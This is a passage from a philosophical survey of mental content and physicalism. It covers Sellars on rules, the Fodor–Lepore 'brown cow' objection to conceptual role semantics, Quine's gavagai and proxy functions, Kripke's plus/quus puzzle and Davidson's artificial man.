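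Sellars thought that English predicates do the same job as Jumblese arrangements, but with an extra word. Developing a remark of Wittgenstein's, he held that "saw" serves to put the names "Ann" and "Bill" into a particular arrangement, with "saw" between them. This removes one source of Russell's puzzle about unity. Russell wondered what joins seeing to Ann and Bill when all three are items on a list, but a Jumblese sentence contains only the two names, and their arrangement expresses the seeing. We still need to explain why that arrangement means seeing. As with "Dara swims", another community could interpret the same arrangement differently, so only its role in people's lives can determine what it means.

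Natural languages are less compressed than Jumblese. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore maintain that a sentence expressing the proposition that John loves Mary has one constituent that refers to John, one that refers to Mary and one that expresses loving. They regard this as a substantive generalisation about natural languages, and an invented language doesn't refute it. Jumblese does show that a system can be systematic without having a separate symbol for each part of its contents. Somebody searching Carl's brain for the vehicle that represents seeing might therefore find no separate symbol, only a way in which the vehicles for Ann and Bill are modified or related. Fodor could accept this, since Jumblese still has a grammar and reusable names, and any mechanism that used it would have to respond to how its signs are written.

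### Structure in animal thought

Sellars later applied the idea to creatures without language. According to Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellars' Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, Sellars introduced the notion of a "representational system" in 1980 as part of a naturalistic explanation of how the mind is connected to reality. In *Mental events* (1981), Sellars described such systems as something like maps, which an animal uses to locate itself and guide its behaviour, and which natural selection can produce. A state in such a system can pick out an object and represent it as being a certain way without having a separate part for each task, as in Jumblese.

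In O'Shea's summary, Sellars distinguished "Aristotelian" systems, which contain explicit counterparts of logical words such as "and", "not" and "all", from "Humean" systems, which lack them. A dog with a Humean system might pass from representing smoke to expecting fire because it has often met the two together. But it could not represent the generalisation that wherever there is smoke there is fire, so it could not reason from that claim or come to doubt it.

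If Sellars is right, a system can obey some laws of constituency without obeying others. The dog's states could obey composition and some recombination, since it can represent smoke here or there and fire here or there. But it would have no conjunctions to take apart, and no conditionals in which to embed one thought in another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues found that predicate–argument structure and logical operators tend to occur together, which fits Aristotelian systems better. Griffin the parrot's success with the four cups may also be a sign that some animals have more than a Humean system, unless the parrot was only simulating one possibility after another.

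### Rules and physical facts

The rules of chess determine what players may do, so a bishop's role doesn't change when a child pushes one straight down the board. If words get their meaning from their roles, as chess pieces do, those roles must consist in how people *ought* to use words, which seems to be more than a physicist could describe. Suppose Carl says "This is a horse" when he sees a horse and also when he sees a cow on a dark night. A complete record of his movements and brain states would include both responses but would not show that either was a mistake. Fodor's disjunction problem concerned the same example, but Fodor looked for the cause that gives the symbol its meaning, while Sellars needed a standard that makes the response to the cow wrong.

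Sellars also had to avoid a regress. If a child could learn a language only by understanding its rules and obeying them, the child would first need another language in which to understand them. Sellars answered that much of language is *pattern-governed* behaviour. Such behaviour fits a pattern because something has reinforced responses that fit it and suppressed those that don't, and the creature need not intend to follow the pattern. Natural selection did this for the dances of bees, and parents, who have the pattern in mind, do it for children.

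He therefore separated rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. People ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, although nobody can feel sorrow just by deciding to. Similarly, children ought to respond to red things with "This is red". It follows that parents ought to train them to respond this way, but the rule doesn't require the child to do anything. The child conforms to the rule about how things ought to be because the parents obey the rule about what they ought to do. The child learns only later to criticise other speakers and itself.

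Even a fluent adult doesn't infer by obeying rules. Sellars compares someone who passes from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men" with someone who reasons "I am entitled to the first statement, so I am entitled to the second", and then makes the second. Both people make the same two statements in the same order, but only one has inferred the second statement from the first, while the other has reasoned about entitlements. Fodor made a similar point about computers, which must have some rules built in and not merely written down.

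This account stops the regress for the child, but the trainers already have thoughts about what ought to be said. They learned from earlier trainers, and since the series cannot go back forever, something without such thoughts must have started it. Natural selection is the obvious candidate explanation, but Sellars's comparison with bees falls well short of a theory of how the first speakers acquired standards of correctness. Trainers can also be wrong. If everyone in Carl's village mistook cows for horses on dark nights, Carl would still be wrong to call a cow a horse, even though nobody would correct him.

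Roderick Chisholm, the defender of Brentano mentioned in the previous section, raised a more basic objection in his 1956 correspondence with Sellars. He held that noises and marks are about things only because people use them to express thoughts. On his view, to say that "Hund" means *dog* in German is to say that German speakers use the word to express their thoughts about dogs. So if Jones's neighbours spoke meaningfully, their speech already expressed thoughts, and Jones merely noticed them. Sellars agreed that the neighbours had been thinking all along and that their thoughts had caused their speech. But he claimed that we can understand what it is for speech to have meaning without first having the concept of a thought, because "means" classifies words by their role.

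Neither persuaded the other, but a physicalist need not decide which concept comes first. Molecules existed and caused things before anyone modelled them on balls, and thoughts could likewise have existed before speech even if we understand them by way of speech. The physicalist does need to describe the roles without mentioning content. Sellars thought this could be done for the regularities in a language, including our own, and that we use translations only because the regularities are hard to spell out. But a list of regularities doesn't state what anyone ought to do. In other writings, Sellars said that talk of what ought to be is causally but not logically reducible to talk of what is. The full causal history of Carl's speech would include his training and other people's corrections, but no separate norms acting on him. Nobody could deduce from that history alone that he ought not to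 call the cow a horse.

Sellars's proposal is consistent with the weaker form of physicalism, on which physical facts determine mental facts. Two physically identical worlds would contain the same training and the same corrections, so a follower of Sellars can hold that the same utterances would be mistakes in both. But the proposal doesn't specify which physical facts make them mistakes. Without that, Sellars has shown how a physical creature could come to follow a pattern, but has only promised to explain why that pattern is the standard, rather than another that fits the creature's behaviour equally well.

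### Brown cows

Later philosophers, including Ned Block and Hartry Field, developed versions of *conceptual role semantics*, on which the meaning of a word or inner symbol is its role in inference, perception and action. Many of these versions describe roles in terms of causes, dispositions or probabilities, without mentioning rules. These theories handle Carl's two ways of thinking of Ann well. He infers different things from "My neighbour is here" and "Dr Reed is here", so the two expressions have different roles. They therefore give him two constituents, as Frege thought, rather than one constituent with two vehicles, as Fodor thought.

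In 1991 Fodor and Lepore raised a problem about how roles combine. Their argument has two premises:

1. The meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together.
2. The inferential role of a complex expression does not depend only on the inferential roles of its parts and how they are put together.

Fodor and Lepore argue that meanings are not inferential roles, because the meaning of a phrase is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, and inferential roles don't combine in this way. They defend the first premise by what it explains, including systematicity and people's ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. For the second, they imagine someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous. This person infers "dangerous" from "brown cow", so the inference is part of the role that "brown cow" has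 for them. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" comes from "cow", which already leads to "animal", and the inference to "not-green cow" comes from "brown", which already leads to "not green". But the person doesn't think that cows in general are dangerous, or brown things, so the inference to "dangerous" seems to come from a belief about brown cows rather than from either word.

Defining roles in terms of probability, as Field did, does not seem to help. Suppose Dora and Emil each believe that the district has 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and that 10 of the cows are brown. Dora thinks that 9 of the brown cows are dangerous and that nothing else is. Emil thinks that the only dangerous things are 9 white cows and 9 brown dogs.

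| Probability of being dangerous | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| a cow | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| a brown thing | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| a brown cow | 90% | 0% |

They agree about cows and about brown things but not about brown cows, so the third figure cannot depend on the first two alone.

A defender of roles might restrict meaning to *analytic* inferences, those that the meanings of the words guarantee. The inference to "brown animal" would then count toward the meaning of "brown cow", but not the inference to "dangerous". Fodor and Lepore object that this explains meaning by roles and then uses meaning to select the roles. It also threatens the physicalist's project, because a computer can model inference as one state causing another, but nobody has a causal theory of what makes an inference analytic. Quine had also persuaded many philosophers that the distinction between analytic and other inferences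 has no principled basis. Composition by itself guarantees the step from "brown cow" to "brown", because "brown" is part of the phrase, but it doesn't separate "animal" from "dangerous", since neither word occurs in the phrase. Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can consistently accept conceptual role semantics and composition while rejecting analytic inferences.

They also reject the suggestion that being analytic is a matter of degree, because composition would then hold only to a degree, and a language that could express "Ann saw Bill" would only "sort of" be able to express "Bill saw Ann". This is awkward for Sellars, who held that sameness of meaning comes in degrees, as similarity of role does. He could reply that once we have chosen how finely to classify, the roles at that level combine exactly. But he would still have to show that some level includes the step from "cow" to "animal"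 and leaves out the step from "cow" to "dangerous".

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, thinks that the problem is an illusion. His example is a person who infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake". If that inference belongs to the role of the phrase, he argues, then "dangerous if rattling" belongs to the role of "snake", and the role of the whole follows from the roles of the parts after all. Sentences have inferential roles in the first place, and the role of a word is something we construct from them. On his proposal, the semantic value of a sentence is a pair,

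⟨inferences to the sentence, inferences from the sentence⟩,

and the value of a word is the set of such pairs for all the sentences that contain it. The table about Dora and Emil does not refute a theory like this, because it gives only a few probabilities, and on Field's view the role of a sentence includes its probability given every other sentence. Given "This is a cow", Dora assigns a probability of 90% to "This brown thing is dangerous", and Emil assigns 0%. The roles of their sentences about brown things therefore already differ.

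Block calls this *hyper-compositionality*, because each word carries information about all the others. He concedes that it makes compositionality easy to satisfy. To find the value of "Water floats ships", one can search the value of "water" for the pair that contains that sentence. This resembles the lookup table in the first section, where every answer was right because somebody had entered it in advance. Block distinguishes the existence of a function from parts to wholes, which his theory secures, from an account of how people represent the parts and use them to build representations of the whole. He accepts that only such an account can explain systematicity, and that a theory on which every inference matters needs a separate psychological theory to supply it. His reply therefore refutes the charge of inconsistency but leaves systematicity unexplained.

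Fodor and Lepore also reject Block's order of construction. In a later exchange with Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who developed Sellars's view that meaning depends on rules of inference, they argue that the content of words comes before the content of sentences. They suggest there could even be minds that think *of* things but cannot think *that* anything is so. On their view, Carl can think that Bill saw Ann because he already has the parts. A theory that derives the parts from the sentences needs another explanation for why he has both sentences.

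McCullagh (2003), in *Do inferential roles compose?*, offers several further replies on behalf of role theorists. One is that they need only a finite theory, because the usual argument for composition is that finite creatures can learn a language. They could list "brown cow, so dangerous" as a basic inference, and the list of such inferences would be finite because a brain stores only finitely many beliefs at a time. Another reply uses Brandom's method of describing a word's role by the sentences in which another word can replace it. "Dangerous" can replace "brown" in "Bertha is brown and is a cow", but not in "Bertha is brown and is a dog". The inference then belongs to the role of "brown" alone. Ordinary roles also depend on context in this way. We can infer "John's suit is coloured" from "John's suit is brown", but not "Nothing in the room is coloured" from "Nothing in the room is brown".

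McCullagh also has a simpler reply: speakers who have the words "if" and "and" don't need the inference built into "brown" or "cow". They can believe that if something is brown and a cow, it is dangerous, and the roles of "if" and "and" then let them infer that Bertha is dangerous. This is the most useful reply for a physicalist, because it keeps the belief about brown cows separate from the symbols it contains, and a mechanism like Fodor's copying machine could carry out the inference. But "Cows are animals" could also be a stored belief. If every such inference came from a stored belief, logical inference would no longer distinguish "cow" from "horse", and the difference would have to lie in perception and action. Sellars's entry and departure moves cover perception and action, but Block doubts that anyone could justify counting the look of a dog as part of the meaning of "dog" while leaving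 out the fact that dogs bark.

McCullagh notes that instead of giving "brown" a special role when it occurs with "cow", we could give "cow" a special role when it occurs with "brown". The two theories license the same inferences, just as different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems. He sees no harm in this if a theory of meaning only has to let someone interpret what speakers say, but he accepts that facts about neural processing might favour one theory. A physicalist who wants to know what each constituent contributes to a thought must look for such facts, because the inferences fit both theories equally well.

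## Quine's translator: do physical facts settle the parts of a thought?

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that facts about the brain could settle what each part of a thought contributes to its content. He believed that all facts are physical and concluded that there is no fact about which individual things a person's words refer to, except relative to a chosen scheme of translation.

### A rabbit runs by

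In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who must translate the language of a people no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no knowledge of a related language. Quine called this task *radical translation*. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. This requires guessing which answer means "yes". Suppose the usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok". If the speaker generally answers "Evet" when the linguist repeats the speaker's own remarks back to him, "Evet" probably means "yes". The linguist can then work out which stimulations would prompt the speaker to assent to "Gavagai" and which would prompt dissent. Quine called this pair of classes the sentence's *stimulus meaning*. He defined it by patterns of light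 at the eye rather than by rabbits, because a good fake rabbit would prompt assent too. The definition therefore doesn't mention the speaker's beliefs about what is there, which a physicalist couldn't take for granted.

Suppose "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. The linguist has a good translation of the sentence but still doesn't know what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might apply to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, or brief stages in the lives of rabbits. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of one.

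The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean *rabbit*, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have decided which expression means "is the same as", and a different translation of that expression would fit the answer equally well.

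| "gavagai" | "is the same as" | What the speaker has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is identical to | This rabbit is identical to that rabbit |
| undetached rabbit part | belongs to the same rabbit as | This rabbit part belongs to the same rabbit as that one |

Both translations make the speaker's answer true. If a later answer conflicts with one of them, the linguist can remove the conflict by adjusting the translation of plurals, pronouns or number words.

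### Why sentences come before words

The linguist's evidence is which sentences people assent to and which they dissent from. Quine thought this evidence could settle part of the translation. The linguist can use it to translate reports of what is plainly in view, and words like "and" and "not". He can identify "and", for example, because a speaker assents to a conjunction when ready to assent to both halves. The evidence also shows which sentences a speaker would accept whatever happened, and which pairs of sentences the speaker responds to in the same way.

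To go further, the linguist divides what people say into short recurring pieces and matches these with English words and constructions. Quine called the matches *analytical hypotheses*. The linguist needs them because nobody could translate an unlimited number of sentences one at a time. But the linguist can test them only by the whole-sentence translations they produce, and different sets of hypotheses can produce the same testable translations. Quine pointed out that we can translate "for the sake of" into a language that has no equivalent for some of the phrase's parts. Similarly, "Gavagai" can report that a rabbit is there even if no part of it corresponds to our word "rabbit".

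In practice, linguists assume that a short word is more likely to stand for a conspicuous whole than for its parts. Quine accepted this as a working rule, but not as "a substantive law of speech behavior".

Fodor's inner sentences would make part of the task easier, because a scientist might be able to tell from the physical form of α σ β where one mark ends and the next begins. But Quine's question about "gavagai" applies to α as much as to a spoken word.

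### Translation and reference

The rabbit example has led many readers to confuse two of Quine's claims. *Inscrutability of reference* is the claim that different assignments of things to words can fit all the facts, even if every sentence has a settled translation. *Indeterminacy of translation* is about whole sentences. It says that two translation manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and yet translate some sentence in ways that aren't equivalent and may even differ in truth value. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) wrote that "gavagai" illustrates only inscrutability, since "Rabbit" is a perfectly good translation of the sentence.

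Quine gave an example of inscrutability from a real language in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). The Japanese expression for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a classifier used in counting animals, and a third word. On one analysis, the classifier belongs with the numeral, and the third word applies to each ox. On another, the classifier belongs with the third word, which stands for cattle in bulk, much as in "five head of cattle". The whole expression means the same on both analyses.

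Quine's main argument for indeterminacy of translation begins with physics. Suppose theories A and B contradict each other but agree about every possible observation. A linguist has translated all of a foreign physicist's observation reports and now wants to know which theory she holds. One translation manual attributes A to her and another attributes B, and the two may be equally simple. The linguist can't decide between them by running new experiments, because A and B predict the same results, or by asking her, because her answers can be translated by either manual.

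The force of this argument depends on how much of physics is left open by observation. If only the most abstract theories are left open, we need accept indeterminacy only for beliefs about those theories. Quine himself thought that indeterminacy extended to ordinary claims about bodies, whereas *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* concludes that it comes in degrees and is probably not very high. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, notes that the thesis has awkward consequences for our ordinary notion of belief. If one good manual translates the sentence a person accepts by a true English sentence, and another by a false one, it is hard to say whether the person believes something true. Carl's belief that Ann saw Bill is close enough to observation that this may not be a serious risk for the belief as a whole, though its parts are less secure.

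### Moving every name by one place

Quine later relied on a more general argument for inscrutability, which doesn't depend on any special facts about rabbits. It uses a *proxy function*, which pairs each object with another so that no two objects have the same proxy. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument on the subject. We can check how it works using an example with only three people.

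Suppose that Ann saw Bill, that Claire saw Bill, and that nobody saw anyone else. Let Bill be Ann's proxy, Claire Bill's, and Ann Claire's. On the standard scheme each name refers to its bearer, and "saw" is true of the pairs

⟨Ann, Bill⟩ and ⟨Claire, Bill⟩.

On the shifted scheme each name refers to its bearer's proxy, so "Ann" refers to Bill, "Bill" to Claire and "Claire" to Ann. If nothing else changed, "Ann saw Bill" would be false, because Bill didn't see Claire. So the scheme shifts the verb too, and "saw" is now true of

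⟨Bill, Claire⟩ and ⟨Ann, Claire⟩.

| Sentence | Standard pair | True? | Shifted pair | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann saw Bill | ⟨Ann, Bill⟩ | yes | ⟨Bill, Claire⟩ | yes |
| Bill saw Ann | ⟨Bill, Ann⟩ | no | ⟨Claire, Bill⟩ | no |
| Ann saw Claire | ⟨Ann, Claire⟩ | no | ⟨Bill, Ann⟩ | no |
| Claire saw Ann | ⟨Claire, Ann⟩ | no | ⟨Ann, Bill⟩ | no |
| Bill saw Claire | ⟨Bill, Claire⟩ | no | ⟨Claire, Ann⟩ | no |
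| Claire saw Bill | ⟨Claire, Bill⟩ | yes | ⟨Ann, Claire⟩ | yes |

The general rule is that if f(x) is the proxy of x, then

the shifted "saw" is true of ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ if and only if x saw y.

Other predicates shift in the same way. If only Claire left, then on the shifted scheme "left" is true only of Ann, and "Claire left" is still true. Words like "and" and "not" need no change, because their effect depends only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to. "Somebody saw Bill" also stays true, since each of the three people is the proxy of exactly one of them.

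The two schemes would agree even if the facts were different. If Bill had seen Ann, the shifted "saw" would have been true of ⟨Claire, Bill⟩, and "Bill saw Ann" would have been true on both schemes. The shifted scheme also obeys composition, order, recombination and inference by form, so we can't rule it out by showing that a thinker obeys those laws. With three people there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 schemes of this kind, including the standard one, and with a hundred people the number of schemes has 158 digits.

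*Is Everything a Set?* (Kemp 2017) describes a stranger example from Quine, in which the proxy of a physical object is its complement, meaning everything in the universe except that object. "Spot is spotted" then means that Spot's complement is the complement of a spotted thing, which is true exactly when Spot is spotted.

English speakers will still want to say that "Ann" refers to Ann. Quine agreed, but thought this merely follows from our using our own language in the ordinary way. If we ask what the second "Ann" in that sentence refers to, we need a further language in which to answer. In "Ontological Relativity" he concluded that we can specify what a theory is about only relative to some background language. Donald Davidson, whose own account of thought centered on interpreting strangers, accepted the inscrutability of reference but denied that it could support this relativity, as González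 Hernández (2024) explains in *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo en la formulación*.

### A conclusion from physicalism

Quine kept physicalism and concluded that, since the physical facts fit both schemes, no fact makes one scheme right and the other wrong. Someone could instead take the shifted scheme as a refutation of physicalism, arguing that Carl's thought is plainly about Ann, that no physical fact makes it so, and that some fact is therefore not physical. Quine also rejected the view that each word has a definite meaning even if nobody can discover it. "Ontological Relativity" compares that view to a museum in which meanings are the exhibits and words are their labels, so that changing languages only changes the labels.

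*Word and Object* contains a similar argument about Brentano's thesis. In Quine's version, the thesis is that we can't explain words such as "believes" and "means" without using other words of the same kind. Quine accepted the thesis and thought we could respond either by founding an independent science of such notions or by denying that they belong in science. He chose the second response, and held that our most serious description of the world would mention "only the physical constitution and behavior of organisms".

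Quine didn't want people to stop talking about beliefs. He compared reporting a belief to acting, in which we imagine ourselves in someone else's position and say what we would say there. We can do this even for a mouse. He was also willing to treat "believes that Ann saw Bill" as one long predicate that is true of Carl, rather than as relating Carl to a proposition. This avoids Field's problem. It also leaves a physicalist free to explain why Carl can also think that Bill saw Ann. Quine regarded a disposition to assent as an enduring physical condition, like the solubility of sugar, and the same neural structure might underlie both abilities. But the explanation would be about the parts of the vehicle, and Quine wouldn't accept that they correspond to a single correct division of the content into parts.

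The argument in *Word and Object* has a gap, because dispositions to speak are only some of the physical facts, and two manuals that fit all those dispositions might still differ over what happens in the brain. Quine considered this in 1970. He thought it reasonable to expect a distinct mechanism for every genuinely distinct mental state, but not for every distinction we can draw in everyday talk about the mind. He therefore doubted that the foreign physicist's brain could reveal whether she "really" believed A or B. He was warning against assuming that there is a difference to find, but he did not prove that there is none. In *Quine on matters of fact*, Taylor (2016) argues that even if we grant all of Quine's premises, his arguments establish something weaker than the absence of a fact. Taylor also argues that Quine's conception of such an absence is in tension with his physicalism.

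The obvious physical difference between the schemes is causal. Ann's face and voice have affected Carl's use of "Ann", but Bill's have not. Kemp observes that Quine doesn't seriously consider whether causes might restrict reference. A defender of Quine can reply that the physical facts include the shifted relation as well. One relation connects "Ann" to the woman who caused its use, and another connects it to that woman's proxy, so we need a reason for identifying reference with the first.

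### White rabbits and brown ones

Gareth Evans offered such a reason in "Identity and Predication" (1975). He distinguished a translation manual, which only has to match sentences, from a theory of meaning, which should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words. Suppose the speakers have a word for "white" and use it with "gavagai". They assent to the combination when they see a white rabbit but dissent when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" meant *undetached rabbit part*, they should assent in both cases, since the foot is a white rabbit part.

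A translator could respond that "white" means *belongs to a white rabbit*. But the speakers also talk about white huts, so the word would need another meaning there. *Belongs to something white* would cover both uses, but it would also be true of each toe of the white foot, because the toe belongs to the foot. The translation works only if it specifies that the larger thing must be a rabbit, a hut or some other whole that the speakers care about. Evans concluded that the distribution of white over a whole rabbit explains the use of "white gavagai", and that this is a reason to take "gavagai" as applying to rabbits.

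The argument works well against rabbit parts but less well against a proxy function, which reinterprets "white", "gavagai" and "hut" together by a single rule. A follower of Evans can reply that we could explain everything a speaker says without mentioning the proxies, since she would have to look at the rabbit itself to decide whether its complement is the complement of a white thing. That seems right about explanation, but Quine could still ask why the things that explain a speaker's use of a word must also be the things it refers to. Evans later made a closely related appeal to causal explanation in his test for whether a speaker's understanding of sentences has parts.

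Fodor wanted an answer because asymmetric dependence can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, since a rabbit never causes an inner symbol unless its undetached parts do too. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he looked at how thinkers combine predicates as well as at what causes their symbols. Roughly, if two predicates apply to one thing, a thinker should be ready to apply both at once. Suppose someone points to the front of a rabbit and thinks "this gavagai has ears", then points to the back and thinks "this gavagai has a tail". If her symbol stands for rabbits, she has thought about one thing twice and should conclude that this gavagai has ears and a tail. If it stands for the front half and then for the back half, she has no reason to conclude this.

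Fodor could reasonably claim that her use of "and" shows what it means, because Quine thought that assent was enough to translate it. But the test also works only if "has ears" means *has ears*. If it meant *belongs to something with ears*, and "has a tail" meant *belongs to something with a tail*, both predicates would be true of the rabbit's front half, and she could draw the conclusion while thinking only of parts. Fodor could rule this out if he already knew what caused her to use "has ears", but a rabbit with ears is never present without parts that belong to it, so the same problem arises in identifying the cause.

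### Chomsky's charge

In "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968), the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine held translation to a standard no science could meet. Every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence, in physics as in linguistics, so Quine had discovered nothing special about meaning. Physicists choose the best theory available and take it to describe something real, and in Chomsky's view linguists should be free to do the same.

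Quine replied that indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. Even after we have chosen theory A as the truth about the physical world, we can still translate the foreigner as believing A or as believing B. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* makes this precise by calling two accounts physically equivalent if they are compatible with all the same distributions of fundamental physical states. Two theories about the geometry of space may fit every observation and yet differ physically, so one of them can be right. But if two manuals of translation are physically equivalent, nothing is left to make one right and the other wrong.

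The reply answers Chomsky only if the manuals are physically equivalent, and Chomsky could say that a future psychology might find a difference. Nobody requires biologists to restate their theories in terms of fundamental physics before they claim to have found facts. The same paper argues that any account of how we know that the choice between two biological theories is merely underdetermined, while the choice between two manuals is indeterminate, brings back the distinction between analytic and other truths that Quine rejected. Chomsky's objection is therefore strongest against Quine's confidence that no future science will find a difference. It has less force against the proxy function, because the shifted scheme can redescribe whatever a psychologist finds without changing the truth value of any sentence in her theory.

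### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought that facts about the world make some schemes better than others. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly *natural*, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. The more simply we can define another property in terms of these, the more natural it is. Any collection of objects, however miscellaneous, shares some property, but most such properties are far from natural. Lewis held that what a word means depends both on how well a candidate meaning fits the word's use and on how natural that candidate is.

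The proxy function gives "Ann" an ordinary person to refer to, but it gives "saw" a shifted relation. In the example, Bill has this relation to Claire because the person before Bill in the circle saw the person before Claire. Any definition of the relation has to mention seeing and then add the circle, so seeing is more natural. On Lewis's view, this makes the standard scheme better overall, though both schemes fit everything people say. The same consideration supports plain causation over causation followed by a step to the proxy.

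Lewis thought that favoring natural properties is part of what makes an interpretation correct, just as fitting the evidence is. A physicalist can accept this if physics discovers which properties are natural, and the distinction between natural and other properties is useful elsewhere, for example in saying which regularities are laws. But Quine would see the preference as a good rule for choosing between translations and ask what makes it more than that. Even if Lewis is right, naturalness doesn't decide between the two readings of σ, because the relations *seeing* and *being seen by* are equally natural.

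### Plus and quus

Quine's argument leaves a machine's operations alone and asks what its symbols refer to. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked whether physical facts even settle which operation a machine performs. He defined a function, "quus", as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
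|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose Carl has never added a number as large as 57. Even if he has added all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, none of his answers distinguishes plus from quus. Kripke asked what fact about Carl's past makes it true that he meant plus. If Carl says he was following the rule for counting two heaps together, we can ask whether by "count" he meant *count*, or something that differs from counting only for heaps he has never encountered.

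Kripke made two objections to the claim that an adding machine computes plus whether or not anyone has entered 68 and 57. The first is that a physical machine is finite. If someone enters 600 and 700 into a mechanical adder with three number wheels, it shows 300. We can describe it as an adder that has run out of wheels, or as a machine that does arithmetic on the remainders after division by 1,000 and makes no mistakes. Both descriptions fit every movement of the wheels.

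Second, machines break down. Suppose a gear slips whenever either number is 57 or more, so that the machine shows 5. It may be a faulty adder or a working machine for computing quus. Its designer could tell us what she intended, but a physicalist has to explain her thoughts too. Kripke argued that if the same machine fell from the sky, its physical state alone would not determine which of its movements were malfunctions.

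The usual reply appeals to what a machine or a person would do in ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no faults. Carl would then answer 125, and go on giving sums for numbers of any size. Kripke objected that we have no idea what would happen to Carl if somebody enlarged his brain enough to hold any number, and that he might go mad. We could stipulate that the changes must leave him able to carry out what he means by "plus", but this assumes the fact we were trying to explain. Carl may also have a stable disposition to forget to carry. Ideal conditions would have to remove this disposition as an error, but we can't call it an error unless we already know which function he is trying to compute. Kripke added that what Carl means by "plus" determines what he ought to say, whereas a disposition determines at most what he will say.

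Fodor answered elsewhere that sciences idealise without being able to say everything that would be true in the ideal case. Physicists, for example, use the ideal gas law although all gas molecules have volume. This is a fair defence of idealisation in general, but a physicist can describe a molecule without volume without mentioning the gas law. Something similar seems possible for the adding machine. Each of its three wheels works in the same way and passes a carry to the next. A fourth wheel built like the others would let it add 600 and 700 correctly, and further wheels would let it add larger numbers. To make the machine compute quus, an engineer would have to add a device that detects whether either number has reached 57. The machine's structure therefore gives a reason to choose plus, which a record of its past answers could not.

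Kripke could ask why extending the machine "in the same way" means adding identical wheels rather than wheels that behave differently after the fourth. Lewis's answer was that adding is a more natural way to go on than quadding, Kripke's term for using quus. The two ideas together deal fairly well with a machine whose design is simple and regular. They also bear on the machine that copies α σ β out of a K-record, because its memory is finite too, and we can say it would do the same for records of any length only if we idealise.

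The slipping gear is a harder case. If the machine had it from the beginning, it is as much a part of the structure as the wheels are, and we need a standard for calling it a fault. Brains have no designer to set that standard. Many philosophers have looked for it in natural selection, which explains why creatures have some of their mechanisms. But if none of Carl's ancestors ever gained or lost anything from a sum involving 57 or more, a mechanism for quus would have served them as well as one for addition.

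## Davidson's artificial man: content assigned by interpretation

### Building Art

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, asked how much a complete knowledge of physics would reveal about what people think. In "The Material Mind" (1973), collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he imagines scientists who understand the brain perfectly and build a man, called Art, out of a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art matches a human being in every known physical respect. He winces when a pin pricks him and seems to answer questions, and his makers can explain each of his movements in terms of physics.

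Suppose someone asks Art what happened and he produces the sounds "Ann saw Bill". His makers can trace the events in his head that led to the sounds. Davidson is willing to assume that if Art has a thought then, it is one of those events. But he denies that the makers' knowledge would give them a strict law of the form "anyone in physical state P is thinking that Ann saw Bill".

If people had had this thought on forty occasions, the makers could join the forty physical descriptions with "or", and the result would fit those occasions and no others. But it would not cover a forty-first, and a law has to cover new cases. Davidson draws an analogy with a theorem of Tarski's. A consistent language that is rich enough to describe each of its own true sentences cannot contain a predicate that applies to all the true ones and only those. Physics might likewise be able to describe each thought about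 Ann and Bill without having a predicate that covers them all. Davidson admitted that he had no comparable proof about the mind.

Davidson rejected two popular arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that no physical description could fit all greetings, because a man can greet a woman by bowing, winking or whistling. Davidson called this point fatuous, because there are also endless ways for something to acquire a positive charge. The second is that the same gesture can mean "yes" in Austria and "no" in Greece. But the two gestures occur in different physical surroundings, and a physical description can include the surroundings, or even the past. For example, a "supereclipse", defined as an eclipse of the moon that follows an eclipse of the sun within two weeks, would be a respectable physical concept. Davidson's own argument starts from how anyone could find out what Art thinks.

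### Finding the parts of a sentence

Art's makers might know exactly which patterns of light cause him to say "That's a whale". Davidson asks what Art would say if he learned that the animal in front of him was not a mammal, or if the whale looked tiny and he believed he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. The answers depend on what Art means by "mammal" and what else he believes. The same problem arises with people. Someone who says "That's a shooting star" may think that some stars are small and cold, or may use "star" for meteorites and have ordinary opinions about stars. An interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, a task Davidson called *radical interpretation*, and can often adjust one to compensate for the other.

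To carry it out, the interpreter needs a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence the speaker might use. Davidson adapted Tarski's method for this purpose. For a very small part of English, three axioms are enough:

1. "Ann" refers to Ann.
2. "Bill" refers to Bill.
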